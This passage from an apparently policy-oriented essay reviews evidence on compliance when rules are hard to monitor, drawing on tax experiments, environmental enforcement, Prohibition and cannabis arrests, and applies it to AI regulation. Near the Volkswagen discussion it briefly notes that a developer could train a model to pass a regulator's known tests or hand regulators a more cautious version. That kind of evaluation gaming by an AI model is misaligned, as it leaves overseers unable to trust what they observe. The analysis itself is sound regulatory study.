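In the other experiment, the authority told a random selection of small firms it suspected of evasion that they would be audited. Their suppliers, which it had not threatened, then paid more tax, but their business customers did not. Pomeranz's explanation is that a firm expecting an audit has to account for the purchases it deducted, so its suppliers find it riskier to leave those sales off their own tax returns.

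Two firms can still agree to trade in cash without a receipt, as they might in Acemoglu and Jackson's model. But then the buyer gives up the deduction, so the seller has to offer a discount to make up for it.

### A church tax that nobody checked

People might still pay some tax without any risk of detection. To test this, researchers need a tax that the authority openly fails to enforce, and they need to know what each person owes. Dwenger and colleagues found such a tax in Bavaria, where Protestant church members owe a local church tax of 5 to 100 euros a year, depending on income.

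Every May, the church sends its members a letter that explains the tax, which they are legally required to pay, and asks them to work out what they owe and transfer the money. The church could find every underpayment by comparing members' payments with their income tax records, but it had never done so, and this was widely known. The researchers made the comparison for about 35,000 people.

Among those who received the usual letter in 2012, 21 percent paid at least what they owed and 79 percent paid less. Of those who paid less, 92 percent paid nothing. The model of a self-interested taxpayer with a p of zero therefore predicted exactly what nearly three in four people paid.

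The 21 percent includes people who had other reasons to give. About 12 percent of all members paid exactly what they owed, and 9 percent paid more, which the church encourages and treats as a donation. Dwenger and colleagues take the cluster at exactly the legal amount as evidence that people felt a duty to obey the law, because those who merely liked supporting the church would have little reason to stop at that figure. However, the letter lists an amount for each income bracket, and some people may have taken that amount as a suggested donation. Fundraising letters usually get a response from only 2 to 5 percent of recipients, though, even when charities write to people who already sympathise with them. This suggests that the legal obligation mattered to many of those who paid.

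Some members may have paid because they wrongly believed that the church checked. The researchers tested this by sending one group a letter that said the church did not check. The letter had no significant effect on the share of people who evaded the tax, though people who had evaded it before paid slightly less.

#### What changed when the church threatened audits

The church told other members by letter that it would check 10, 20 or 50 percent of payments. Their odds of evading rather than paying the exact amount fell by about 24 percent compared with people who learned that there were no checks. But most previous evaders still paid nothing, and their average shortfall fell by less than 3 percentage points, from 96 percent of what they owed.

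The 50 percent threat worked about as well as the 10 percent one. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to the general message that the church was getting stricter rather than to the number. The church had also never fined anybody, and the letter didn't mention a fine. The church did carry out the checks, but it penalised nobody who failed one. If people doubted that failing a check would have consequences, even a 50 percent audit rate would not have been much of a threat.

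A more specific threat produced a stronger response. One letter said that the church would check half of those who paid 10 euros or less, and nobody who paid more. Many people then paid just over 10 euros. The letter brought in more money from people who would otherwise have paid little or nothing, but it also showed people with high incomes how to underpay without being checked.

A shorter, clearer letter with no threat reduced evasion about as much as the audits did. It put the deadline and the amounts on the front page and made the legal duty more prominent. The odds of evading fell by about 29 percent compared with the old letter. Some of the apparent evaders may not have understood what the church was asking for.

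#### Thanks, prizes and appeals

The researchers also tried to strengthen people's own motives for paying. Some letters offered payers a chance of being thanked by name in a newspaper or of winning up to 1,000 euros. People who had already been giving more than they owed gave more, but previous evaders paid even less. Dwenger and colleagues think this is probably because a reward makes the tax look voluntary, which pleases donors but gives evaders an excuse. Telling people how the money helped their parish, or what the average payer had paid, had little effect on either group.

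Audit threats did not discourage people who were already paying. In the published version of the study, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) conclude that deterrence did not displace people's own motives. Church members learned only that somebody might check. In the Haifa day-care centres, by contrast, a fine for lateness backfired, perhaps because parents then knew the price of being late.

The experiment is the closest tax researchers have come to measuring compliance when p is zero, but the 21 percent may overestimate compliance with most other rules. Nobody owed more than 100 euros, the money went to a cause that church members had at least nominally chosen, and a letter reminded them every year. People who object to the tax can also leave the church, although only about 1 percent of members do so each year.

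### The tax on purchases from other states

American states long had a similar rule without the yearly letter. Most states tax retail sales, and if a resident buys something from a seller in another state who does not collect the tax, the resident owes a "use tax". A resident of a state with a 7 percent rate who ordered a 1,000-dollar camera by post from such a seller was supposed to declare the purchase and pay the state 70 dollars.

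For decades, states had to rely on buyers to do this. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court confirmed that a state could not make a seller collect the tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. States could not practically inspect every household's parcels. In 2013 California estimated that it collected only about 4 percent of the use tax due on sales by out-of-state sellers. Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted that figure two years later when he suggested that the Court should reconsider its rule.

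The 4 percent figure is weaker evidence against a sense of duty than it looks, because many buyers had never heard of the tax, and those who wanted to pay had to keep a year's worth of receipts. People who don't know a rule exists cannot follow it out of respect for the law. But a legislator who relies on individuals to report their own hidden conduct should probably expect ignorance and inconvenience, as well as dishonesty, to reduce compliance.

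The Court abandoned the physical-presence rule in June 2018, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. The South Dakota law required sellers to collect the tax if they sold more than $100,000 of goods or services in the state each year or made at least 200 separate sales there. Other states soon passed similar laws. They also required online marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay to collect the tax for the small sellers who use them.

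Buyers now usually pay the tax at the checkout, often without noticing. States achieved this by requiring firms to collect it, since the firms already knew the price and delivery address and handled the payment. They did so without raising fines, auditing households or persuading anyone that use tax was important. This is one of the clearest examples of the fourth view's remedy. It still misses private cash sales, such as the sale of a used bicycle, because no gatekeeper is involved.

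### Moral appeals and threats by letter

If a sense of duty matters, authorities might strengthen it by reminding people of their obligations. Governments have tested this many times by sending different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. In a typical trial, some people receive a moral appeal, others receive a warning about audits or penalties, and a comparison group receives a neutral letter or none.

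*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined the results of around 70 such trials. About a quarter of taxpayers in the comparison groups complied. A simple reminder raised the probability of compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral appeal to the reminder raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a warning about enforcement instead raised it by another 3.2. Out of 1,000 taxpayers, about 250 would comply without a letter, 277 after a simple reminder, 291 after a reminder with a moral appeal and 309 after a reminder with a warning.

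Threats raise compliance more than moral appeals do, but most non-compliers still do not comply after receiving either. The reminder has nearly half the effect of a threat, which suggests that some of the non-compliance is due to forgetfulness and confusion. These taxpayers were also not typical, since their compliance was low to begin with. In some trials, letters went only to people who had already failed to pay, and Antinyan and Asatryan find that letters have more potential with late payers.

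The estimate for moral appeals is fragile. An earlier version, Antinyan and Asatryan (2019), used just over 40 trials and found that moral appeals were ineffective on average and that the effects of threats were small and probably short-lived. Antinyan and Asatryan also report signs that researchers may selectively publish successful trials, which would make all these effects look larger than they are.

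The trials suggest that letters from a government cannot create much of a sense of duty to pay tax. The weak response to these appeals doesn't prove that the duty itself is weak, because in Bavaria the people who felt it were already paying, so a letter could not change what they did.

### Duty, detection and the limits of the comparison

The deterrence view better explains why people pay so much income tax. Evasion is rare where somebody else reports the income and common where nobody does. American states struggled to collect use tax from buyers but can collect it through sellers, and the Chilean experiments indicate that records themselves deter evasion. But about one church member in five complies even when p is zero, so the strict version of the view, that nobody does, is wrong. Some people do comply out of duty, but at this rate most violations of a hard-to-monitor AI rule would continue.

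Even this modest conclusion may not carry over to AI, because tax offices have several advantages that AI regulators lack. The most important is that one party to a payment often has a reason to record what the other would like to hide. An employer documents wages in order to deduct them, and a shop documents its purchases in order to deduct the tax it paid to its supplier. The journalist's readers have no such record, and the developer keeps its own training records, much as a sole proprietor keeps the books.

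Taxpayers also have to file a return every year. Someone who hides income must either fail to file, which the tax office can notice, or sign a false statement. The office can compare returns from different years, so a person who cheats once has to keep later returns consistent with the false one. Journalists do not have to declare each year how many of their articles AI wrote. The training-data summary is closer to a tax return, but the AI Office has no records from third parties to check it against, as tax offices do from employers and banks.

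Tax offices are also old institutions with well-known powers. Their warnings are credible because most people have heard of someone who had to pay. The Bavarian church had no such record of enforcement, and its threat to audit half its members had only a small effect. The AI Office may face the same difficulty until it has imposed some fines.

The evidence is also better for small taxpayers than for large ones. Random audits are good at uncovering unreported self-employment income and other simple evasion, but *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) points out that they include too few very wealthy people and miss sophisticated schemes. An AI developer with a large legal department may have more in common with very wealthy taxpayers than with a plumber or a church member who owes 25 euros.

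## Do firms comply when inspections are rare? Evidence from environmental law

A paper mill is more like an AI developer than most taxpayers are. It is a company with lawyers and engineers that may save a lot of money by breaking the rules and knows much more about its own conduct than any inspector does. Environmental authorities have tried for decades to control such firms with few inspections and modest fines.

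In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why these firms often seemed to comply anyway. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper, describes the same puzzle in three parts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, violators it does pursue can expect a penalty well below the cost of complying, and yet firms comply much of the time. If all of this is right, either the deterrence condition leaves something out or firms obey for other reasons.

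### How closer inspection adds to a small fine

Harrington's answer was that a violation affects how often inspectors come back. In his model of targeted enforcement, the authority divides firms into a lightly watched group and a closely watched one, and moves them between groups according to what inspectors find. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Their numbers also work as an example, and we treat them here as thousands of euros.

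Suppose complying costs a factory 200,000 euros a year. A factory in the lightly watched group has a 20 percent chance of being inspected each year, and the fine for a violation is 50,000 euros. In the closely watched group, the chance is 50 percent and the fine is 300,000 euros. If inspectors catch a lightly watched factory breaking the rules, they move it to the closely watched group. A closely watched factory that passes an inspection has a 90 percent chance of moving back.

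The expected fine is 10,000 euros in one group and 150,000 in the other, so a factory that thinks only about the current year never complies. But suppose it values next year's costs at 90 percent of this year's. Its total present and future costs are then as follows.

| What the factory does | Total cost if it starts lightly watched | Total cost if it starts closely watched |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
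| Complies only when closely watched | €599,000 | €877,000 |
| Never complies | €1,000,000 | €1,500,000 |

A closely watched factory does best to comply. Complying costs it 50,000 euros more in the current year than risking the fine, but gives it a 45 percent chance (50 percent × 90 percent) of returning to the lightly watched group, where its future costs are about 280,000 euros lower. That chance is worth about 110,000 euros.

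A lightly watched factory still breaks the rules. The risk of a transfer adds about 50,000 euros to its expected fine of 10,000, but the total remains far below 200,000. In this example, the prospect of close inspection deters only factories that are already closely inspected and want to get out.

Over many years, the factory is closely watched and complies about 31 percent of the time. Inspectors visit it in 29 percent of years. If they visited at that rate regardless of its record and always imposed the higher fine, the expected fine would be about 88,000 euros and the factory would never comply.

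Making it harder to leave the closely watched group can raise compliance further. If only half of the factories that passed an inspection could leave, the factory would comply in 44 percent of years. But if only one in ten could leave, it would never comply.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play this game for money. With the numbers in the example, the model predicts that everyone complies when closely watched and nobody complies when lightly watched. The students complied 63 percent of the time when closely watched and 11 percent when lightly watched, so they tended to choose the cheaper option, but not reliably.

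There is some evidence that regulators do target past violators. Cason and Gangadharan cite a 1998 study by Eric Helland, which found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for three to six months after catching them in violation. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation for the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere.

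### Whether compliance was as high as the records suggested

Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubted that the puzzle both explanations address exists. In their Norwegian data, firms were inspected less than once a year, detected violators seldom paid fines, and serious violations seemed relatively rare, which appeared to fit Harrington's description. But the authorities were lax mainly about minor violations, and these were common, as the deterrence view predicts. Nyborg and Telle concluded that high compliance was a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

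Official records leave out violations that nobody discovered or reported, so they probably also make firms look more compliant than they are. Heyes (1998) made this point in a review of research on enforcement. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* later reported a small randomised experiment in Norway in which inspectors visiting firms found more violations than firms reported in self-audits.

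American compliance may not have been high either. Cynthia Giles, a former senior enforcement official, estimates that at least 25 percent of regulated firms seriously violate a typical environmental rule. *What Are Water Utilities & States Doing with Compliance Data?*, in Water Finance & Management, reports that she puts the rate at 50 to 70 percent or more for many rules with large health consequences. Giles thinks a rule's design matters more than enforcement, and that a good rule makes compliance the easiest option even without inspections.

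These doubts weaken the case that firms obey without being made to, but don't refute it. If a quarter of firms seriously violate a typical rule, up to three-quarters do not, and for some of those the expected fine may be well below the cost of complying.

### How one fine can deter many firms

Firms may also comply because they see what happens to others. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they released into rivers and lakes. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year.

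The records contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged 48,000 dollars, so the expected penalty was about 2,700 dollars per violation. Yet in the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across all the mills in the same state.

Almost all of this effect came from what other mills learned about the regulator from the fine. That alone reduced violations by about 64 percent, and adding any further effect on the fined mill brought the total to only 67 percent. In the second year, the effect on mills across the state shrank to about 27 percent. Formal warnings and orders without fines had no detectable effect, and one more inspection achieved much less than one more fine.

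A fine can do this with little enforcement because every mill can learn from the same case. Suppose ten mills each think that a violation has a 2 percent chance of leading to a fine of 500,000 dollars, which makes the expected penalty 10,000 dollars. If the state then fines one mill and all ten raise their estimate to 6 percent, the expected penalty triples at every mill. In Lukyanov's model of audit silence, a single visible audit had a similar effect on one firm's expectations.

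Announcements may not be enough to change these beliefs. In Telle's experiment, telling firms that audits would become more frequent had no effect on compliance, but an actual audit substantially improved the audited firm's later conduct.

The paper-mill result rests on just 24 fines by eight authorities, and on pollution data that the mills reported themselves. If fines frightened mills into hiding violations, compliance would appear to improve. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did. But inspectors had to discuss the visit with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cleaned up temporarily for the visit.

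The monthly reports also limit how far the result applies to hard-to-monitor rules. The mills' own reports already revealed most known violations, so the remaining uncertainty was whether the state would punish them. A fine could change how likely the mills thought punishment was. It would be less alarming to a firm whose violations the regulator cannot find.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Firms that fear detection may also learn when they are not being monitored. US law requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit, but many of the monitors that check this run only one day in six. For years, the EPA published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution around these monitors on the days they were off.

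On average, the air contained 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The difference exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. It disappeared after a monitor closed, and Zou found no such difference around monitors that ran every day. These comparisons make coincidence an unlikely explanation.

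The evidence doesn't show who was responsible for the gaps in pollution between days when the monitors were running and days when they weren't. The EPA uses these monitors to judge counties rather than single factories, and local governments want to avoid the costly restrictions that follow a failure. Zou found that cities were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, asking people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. Industry may have contributed too. The gaps were larger in areas with many manufacturers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and so can shift production more easily than a power station.

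Monitoring every day would remove the opportunity to pollute more on unmonitored days, but in the early 1990s it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. Keeping the dates secret is cheaper. The EPA stopped publishing its schedule in December 2024, after its inspector general, an internal watchdog, raised concerns.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) had less clear results than Zou's study. It found about 9 percent more pollution on unmonitored days at sites that monitored the air one day in three, but its results for sites that did so one day in six were inconclusive. The analysis did not account for other influences on pollution, and the EPA said its own studies didn't support the findings.

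Secret monitoring dates would not help if the people running a monitor could turn it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 monitors to see whether they were off unusually often on days when local governments expected bad air. They found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

Volkswagen is a clearer example of a firm that complied only when observed. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned, and then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving ordinary cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide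 contained the software.

Official tests had missed the violation for years because they followed a known procedure. More tests of the same kind would not have caught it, since the cars passed every time.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Authorities with too few inspectors often make firms hire private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must pay an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor, so an auditor who reports violations may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 factories over two years.

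Half the factories kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

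Under the usual system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Some auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements, because factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

The changes cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. When the same auditors worked under both systems, they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

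The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show whether any one of them, such as random assignment, would have produced the same results alone. Gujarat adopted the main elements of the reform in January 2015, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary from the International Growth Centre, which helped to fund the research.

### Random inspections or inspectors' judgement

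The same team also studied the Gujarat regulator's own inspections. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a set of factories chosen at random instead of by officials.

Compliance improved only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose. Officials normally concentrated on the factories they expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received less than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

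The evidence from Gujarat is a serious objection to spending a small inspectorate's whole budget on random audits. It also shows that discretion need not lead to selective enforcement. Officials there treated factories very unequally, but largely according to how much pollution they expected from each, and so roughly according to the seriousness of the violation.

Random checks are still useful. They were one of the changes that together made the private auditors more honest, and a guaranteed minimum number of inspections can stop firms from concluding that the inspector is powerless. To use discretion well, officials also need some idea of where the violations are. Even in Gujarat, where the pollution came from factories with visible chimneys and drains, the regulator's information was poor, and the researchers found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. If a violation gives no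 outward sign, officials who choose whom to inspect may do no better than chance, and may target firms they dislike.

### Violations that came to light unexpectedly

Sometimes scientists, rather than inspectors, find evidence that a rule is being broken. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed that by 2010 they would stop producing CFC-11, a gas manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected, and concluded that somebody was probably making it again.

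Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and campaigners found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas. China then took action against illegal production, and global emissions fell sharply. No factory had reported the violation, but the gas had escaped into air that scientists anywhere could sample. Detection still took several years, and the atmospheric measurements could identify a region but not particular factories.

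Illegal discharges from ships are harder to measure because a ship can pump oily waste into the open sea at night. But its engineers know about it, and the ship must record what it does with the waste. American prosecutors often charge shipping companies with bringing a false record into an American port, which is easier to prove than a discharge at sea. A court can award up to half of the resulting fine to people whose information led to the conviction.

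A newly hired engineer on a Princess Cruise Lines ship reported an illegal pipe that bypassed the ship's pollution controls. The company pleaded guilty and agreed in 2016 to pay 40 million dollars, and the engineer received a reward of about 1 million dollars. Cases like this show that rewards can reach people with decisive evidence, but not what share of illegal discharges the rewards help uncover.

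### What carries over to AI firms

Targeted enforcement is well suited to regulating the developers of the largest AI models, because there are few of them and regulators know who they are. Suppose an office supervises 20 developers, five of which have recent violations, and can carry out 10 audits a year. It could audit those five every year, along with a third of the other 15. A developer would then have a reason to stay out of the first group, as long as it could leave after a clean audit.

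A first fine might also affect the whole industry, since developers will probably follow each other's cases closely. It would have the greatest effect on duties whose violation is easy to see, such as publishing a required document. A fine for secretly using forbidden books would show that the regulator is willing to punish, but if the case depended on a lucky leak, other developers might just guard their messages better.

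Bad publicity alone is a less certain deterrent. AI developers sell to the public and may care more about their reputations than paper mills do, but formal warnings had no detectable effect on the mills. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that American paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions. This suggests that auditing a large developer achieves little unless enforcement follows.

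When AI developers choose and pay their outside auditors, those auditors face the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an industry-funded pool and have a second team repeat some of the tests. But few people may be qualified to audit the most advanced models, and many of them may have worked for the developers or hope to.

Engineers at AI companies are in a similar position to ships' engineers, but often have more to lose. If the EU paid informants up to half of the fine, as American courts can in ship cases, an engineer could receive up to 7.5 million euros from a 15-million-euro fine. That is well above the nearly 2 million dollars in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. But the reward would depend on winning the case, so a careful engineer would discount it heavily.

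The Volkswagen case shows the risk of relying on tests that developers can anticipate. A developer that knows a regulator's questions can train its model to answer them well, or give the regulator a more cautious version than its customers use. Inspectors could copy the West Virginia researchers by opening ordinary accounts and sending new questions that look like normal use. These questions would show how the model behaves, but not which books the developer trained it on.

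## Do unenforced rules fall unevenly and lower respect for law? Evidence from prohibition

Alcohol and drug laws are harder to enforce than environmental rules. Environmental inspectors know which factories to visit, but millions of people can break alcohol and drug laws at home, and nobody reports an illegal sale that both the buyer and the seller wanted. Critics who say that unenforceable rules lead to selective enforcement and weaken respect for law often have these laws in mind.

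Low detection is only one of the problems with these laws, so comparing them with AI rules needs care. Many of them also carry prison sentences, create profitable illegal markets and forbid something that much of the public sees nothing wrong with. Under Prohibition, for example, bootleggers could bribe officials because illegal alcohol made so much money. A rule that is just as hard to monitor but creates no such profits need not lead to the same corruption.

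### Whether Prohibition reduced drinking

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Nobody kept sales figures for illegal alcohol, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Drinking fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered within several years to between 60 and 70 percent, and was still at about that level just after Prohibition ended.

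Prohibition did not cause the whole fall in drinking. Drinking had been declining since 1910 and reached its lowest point during the depression of 1921, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of Prohibition. Miron was more sceptical in a later paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), which concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Forbidding alcohol may have made it more attractive, or illegal sellers may have kept prices low by avoiding taxes and regulations. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, and estimated that national Prohibition reduced them by 10 to 20 percent. Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop, so these deaths are weak evidence about moderate drinkers.

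Together, the estimates suggest that Prohibition probably reduced drinking, but by much less than the initial drop implies. A law can therefore change behaviour even when millions of people break it.

Prohibition doesn't show what an unenforced law can do, because the government enforced it on a large scale. According to the Wickersham Commission's official inquiry, *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), federal courts finished nearly eight times as many Prohibition cases in 1930 as there were federal prosecutions of all kinds pending in 1914.

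Enforcement worked best against saloons. The Wickersham Commission found that workers had become more efficient and that living standards had risen among the families social workers dealt with. It credited these gains mainly to closing the saloons rather than to the attempt to stop everyone drinking. A saloon has to let customers find it, so the police can find it too. Federal agents had meanwhile given up trying to stop people making wine and beer at home. In 1931 the Commission recommended the fourth view's remedy: opening dealers' records to inspectors, who could then trace industrial alcohol that bootleggers were turning into drink.

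The Commission also thought the narcotics laws caused fewer difficulties than Prohibition because the public firmly supported them, even though narcotics were enormously profitable and even easier to smuggle than alcohol. If so, public disagreement with Prohibition did more damage to it than the low chance of getting caught did. But far fewer people wanted narcotics, which would also have made those laws easier to enforce.

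### The risk of arrest for using cannabis

Cannabis law allows a better estimate of the probability of detection, because people report their drug use in surveys and the police record arrests. In *How Risky Is Marijuana Possession?*, Nguyen and Reuter (2012) combined the two for the United States from 1982 to 2008 and estimated a user's yearly risk of arrest for possession at between 0.8 and 1.8 percent.

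That may be too low, because they also report about 800,000 arrests in 2008 and a usage rate of nearly 10 percent, which would make the yearly risk of arrest closer to 3 percent. Someone who used cannabis 100 times a year would then face a risk of about 1 in 3,000 each time, or about 1 in 12,000 using the lowest yearly estimate.

A 1 percent chance of arrest each year adds up to about a 9.6 percent chance of at least one arrest in ten years, and a 2 percent chance adds up to about 18 percent. That could deter people who think that far ahead, but there is little sign that the rising risk put people off between 1992 and 2000. The yearly risk rose by 80 percent in that period, and the share of people using cannabis rose by almost 60 percent. Nguyen and Reuter note that use might have risen even more without the arrests.

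The average also hides a large difference in arrest risk between Black and White adults, who used cannabis at almost identical rates.

| Adults | Arrests per 100,000 people, 1991 | Arrests per 100,000 people, 2008 | A user's yearly risk, 1991 | A user's yearly risk, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 219 | 716 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| White | 108 | 217 | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Some of the gap could come from errors in the surveys. In an earlier study that Nguyen and Reuter cite, 20 percent of Black respondents and 8 percent of White respondents denied having used cannabis when they had. Correcting for denials at those rates would reduce the 2008 gap from about 2.9 times to 2.5. Black users also reported using cannabis on slightly more days than White users, 131 a year compared with 115. After both adjustments, Black users would still be more than twice as likely as White users to face arrest.

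More recent figures also cover other drugs. A 2016 US Department of Justice investigation found that police in Baltimore arrested Black residents for drug possession at five times the rate of other residents, according to *Exploring Black civil society perspectives of drug decriminalization reforms*. *Arresting Progress* (2026), an analysis of FBI data by FWD.us, a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, found that arrests for drug possession rose in 2025 while serious crime fell.

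### How street policing creates unequal risks

No American possession law names a racial group, and a gap can arise even if every officer treats people alike. Suppose cannabis users face a 4 percent yearly risk of arrest in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods and a 1 percent risk elsewhere. If 60 percent of Black users and 20 percent of White users live in the heavily patrolled areas, their average risks are

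- Black users: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 percent
- White users: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 percent.

Black users are then 1.75 times as likely to be arrested, although the police treat everyone in the same neighbourhood identically. A low detection rate makes such a gap possible, because where police patrolled would make no difference if they caught every user.

In New York, for example, police concentrated on minor offences from the 1990s in the hope of preventing serious ones. Between 1996 and 2011 they made 586,320 arrests for possessing small amounts of marijuana in public view. Human Rights Watch (2012) found that most of these arrests took place in poor neighbourhoods with mainly minority populations. In 2000, Black residents made up less than a quarter of the city's population but 52 percent of those arrested for smoking marijuana in public, according to research that Nguyen and Reuter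 cite.

*Racial Differences in Marijuana-Users' Risk of Arrest in the United States* (Ramchand, Pacula and Iguchi, 2006) found that Black users were more likely to buy cannabis in risky ways, such as outdoors or from strangers. But these habits explain only a small part of the racial gap in arrests. Patrol patterns don't explain all of it either. Another study of New York found that police stopped members of minority groups more often than White people even after accounting for differences between precincts, so officers' choices probably mattered too. Marijuana arrests also rose nationwide, including in places that hadn't adopted New York's approach, and Nguyen and Reuter found no convincing explanation for the rise.

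Prohibition's burden depended more on wealth. The Wickersham Commission observed that police could shut a small illegal bar much more easily than a large hotel with influential owners, and that rich people could drink in their homes and clubs. It warned that the law could appear to target insignificant people "while the wealthy enjoy immunity".

Punishment also varied from place to place because the courts were overloaded. To clear their backlogs, prosecutors let many defendants plead guilty to minor offences in exchange for light penalties. Across all federal courts, 41 percent of Prohibition convictions in the year to June 1930 led to imprisonment, but in three crowded urban districts the figure was between 4 and 6 percent. A 1929 law made this unequal treatment worse by raising the maximum penalties, which allowed even larger differences between sentences.

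California may be repeating part of this experience. Since December 2024, Proposition 36 has let prosecutors charge people with a felony for repeat drug possession, with treatment as an alternative to prison. *Year One of Prop 36* (Prunty, Lacoe and colleagues, 2026) found that the law operated very differently across the state in its first year.

### What Prohibition did to respect for law

People have often cited the Wickersham Commission as an authority for the claim that unenforced laws weaken respect for law in general. The Commission came close to saying this when it called a large and continuing supply of illegal alcohol "highly prejudicial to respect for law". One member, Henry Anderson, went further in a separate statement, writing that fruitless enforcement was creating disregard "not only for this law but for all laws". The Commission nonetheless opposed repeal. Some members wanted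 to give better enforcement another chance, and others wanted to revise the constitutional amendment immediately.

Neither statement included figures on whether people obeyed other laws less. The Commission relied heavily on officials, social workers, employers and campaigners. They could describe the public mood, but they could hardly know whether a man who visited an illegal bar had also become more likely to cheat on his taxes.

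Much of the lost respect that the Commission described also came from how the government enforced the law. The Commission listed illegal searches, shootings, badly chosen agents and corruption. Lawyers complained that federal courts had lost their dignity by doing the work of police courts. These are good reasons to enforce a law competently and within limits, but they are weak evidence about the effects of a law that officials mostly leave alone.

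Crime rates wouldn't show whether prohibition lowered respect for law either. Gangs that fought over the alcohol trade committed many crimes because the trade was illegal and profitable, even if nobody else's respect for law had changed. A better test would look at offences unrelated to alcohol. By 1917, 26 states had passed their own prohibition laws, so researchers could compare how obedience to other laws changed there after 1920 with how it changed in states where the ban was new. They would still have to separate the effect of widespread violations from that of resentment at the ban.

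The cannabis figures offer a crude check on whether people who break one law go on to break others. Between 1991 and 2008, the share of Americans who reported using cannabis in the past year rose from about 6.5 to 9.8 percent, while arrests for property and violent offences remained stable. This gives no sign of such an effect, but many other things affect the number of arrests and could easily hide a small one.

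The evidence that unenforced rules lower respect for law is therefore thin, even with Nadler's experiments, which tested reactions to injustice rather than to lack of enforcement. The evidence that a widely broken law can fall unevenly is much stronger, so legislators should give that complaint more weight.

### What happened when governments reduced the penalty

Removing a penalty could show how much it had affected behaviour. Nguyen and Reuter point to one reason why the effect on cannabis use might be small. A 2009 study compared American states that had decriminalised possession with states that had not, and found that many people were wrong about the penalty in their own state, though regular users knew more. Full legalisation is a less useful test, because it brings shops and advertising as well as an end to arrests.

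Portugal decriminalised the possession of small amounts of all drugs in 2001. Possession remained an administrative offence, and police could send users to a local panel that could fine them or steer them towards treatment. Supporters credit the policy with later falls in overdose deaths and HIV infections. Sceptics reply that Portugal also expanded treatment, so nobody can attribute the whole improvement to the lighter penalty. *Policing and access to harm reduction services among young people* concludes that decriminalisation in places such as Portugal can reduce stigma and police contact and improve access to healthcare, but that the results depend on how governments design and carry out the policy.

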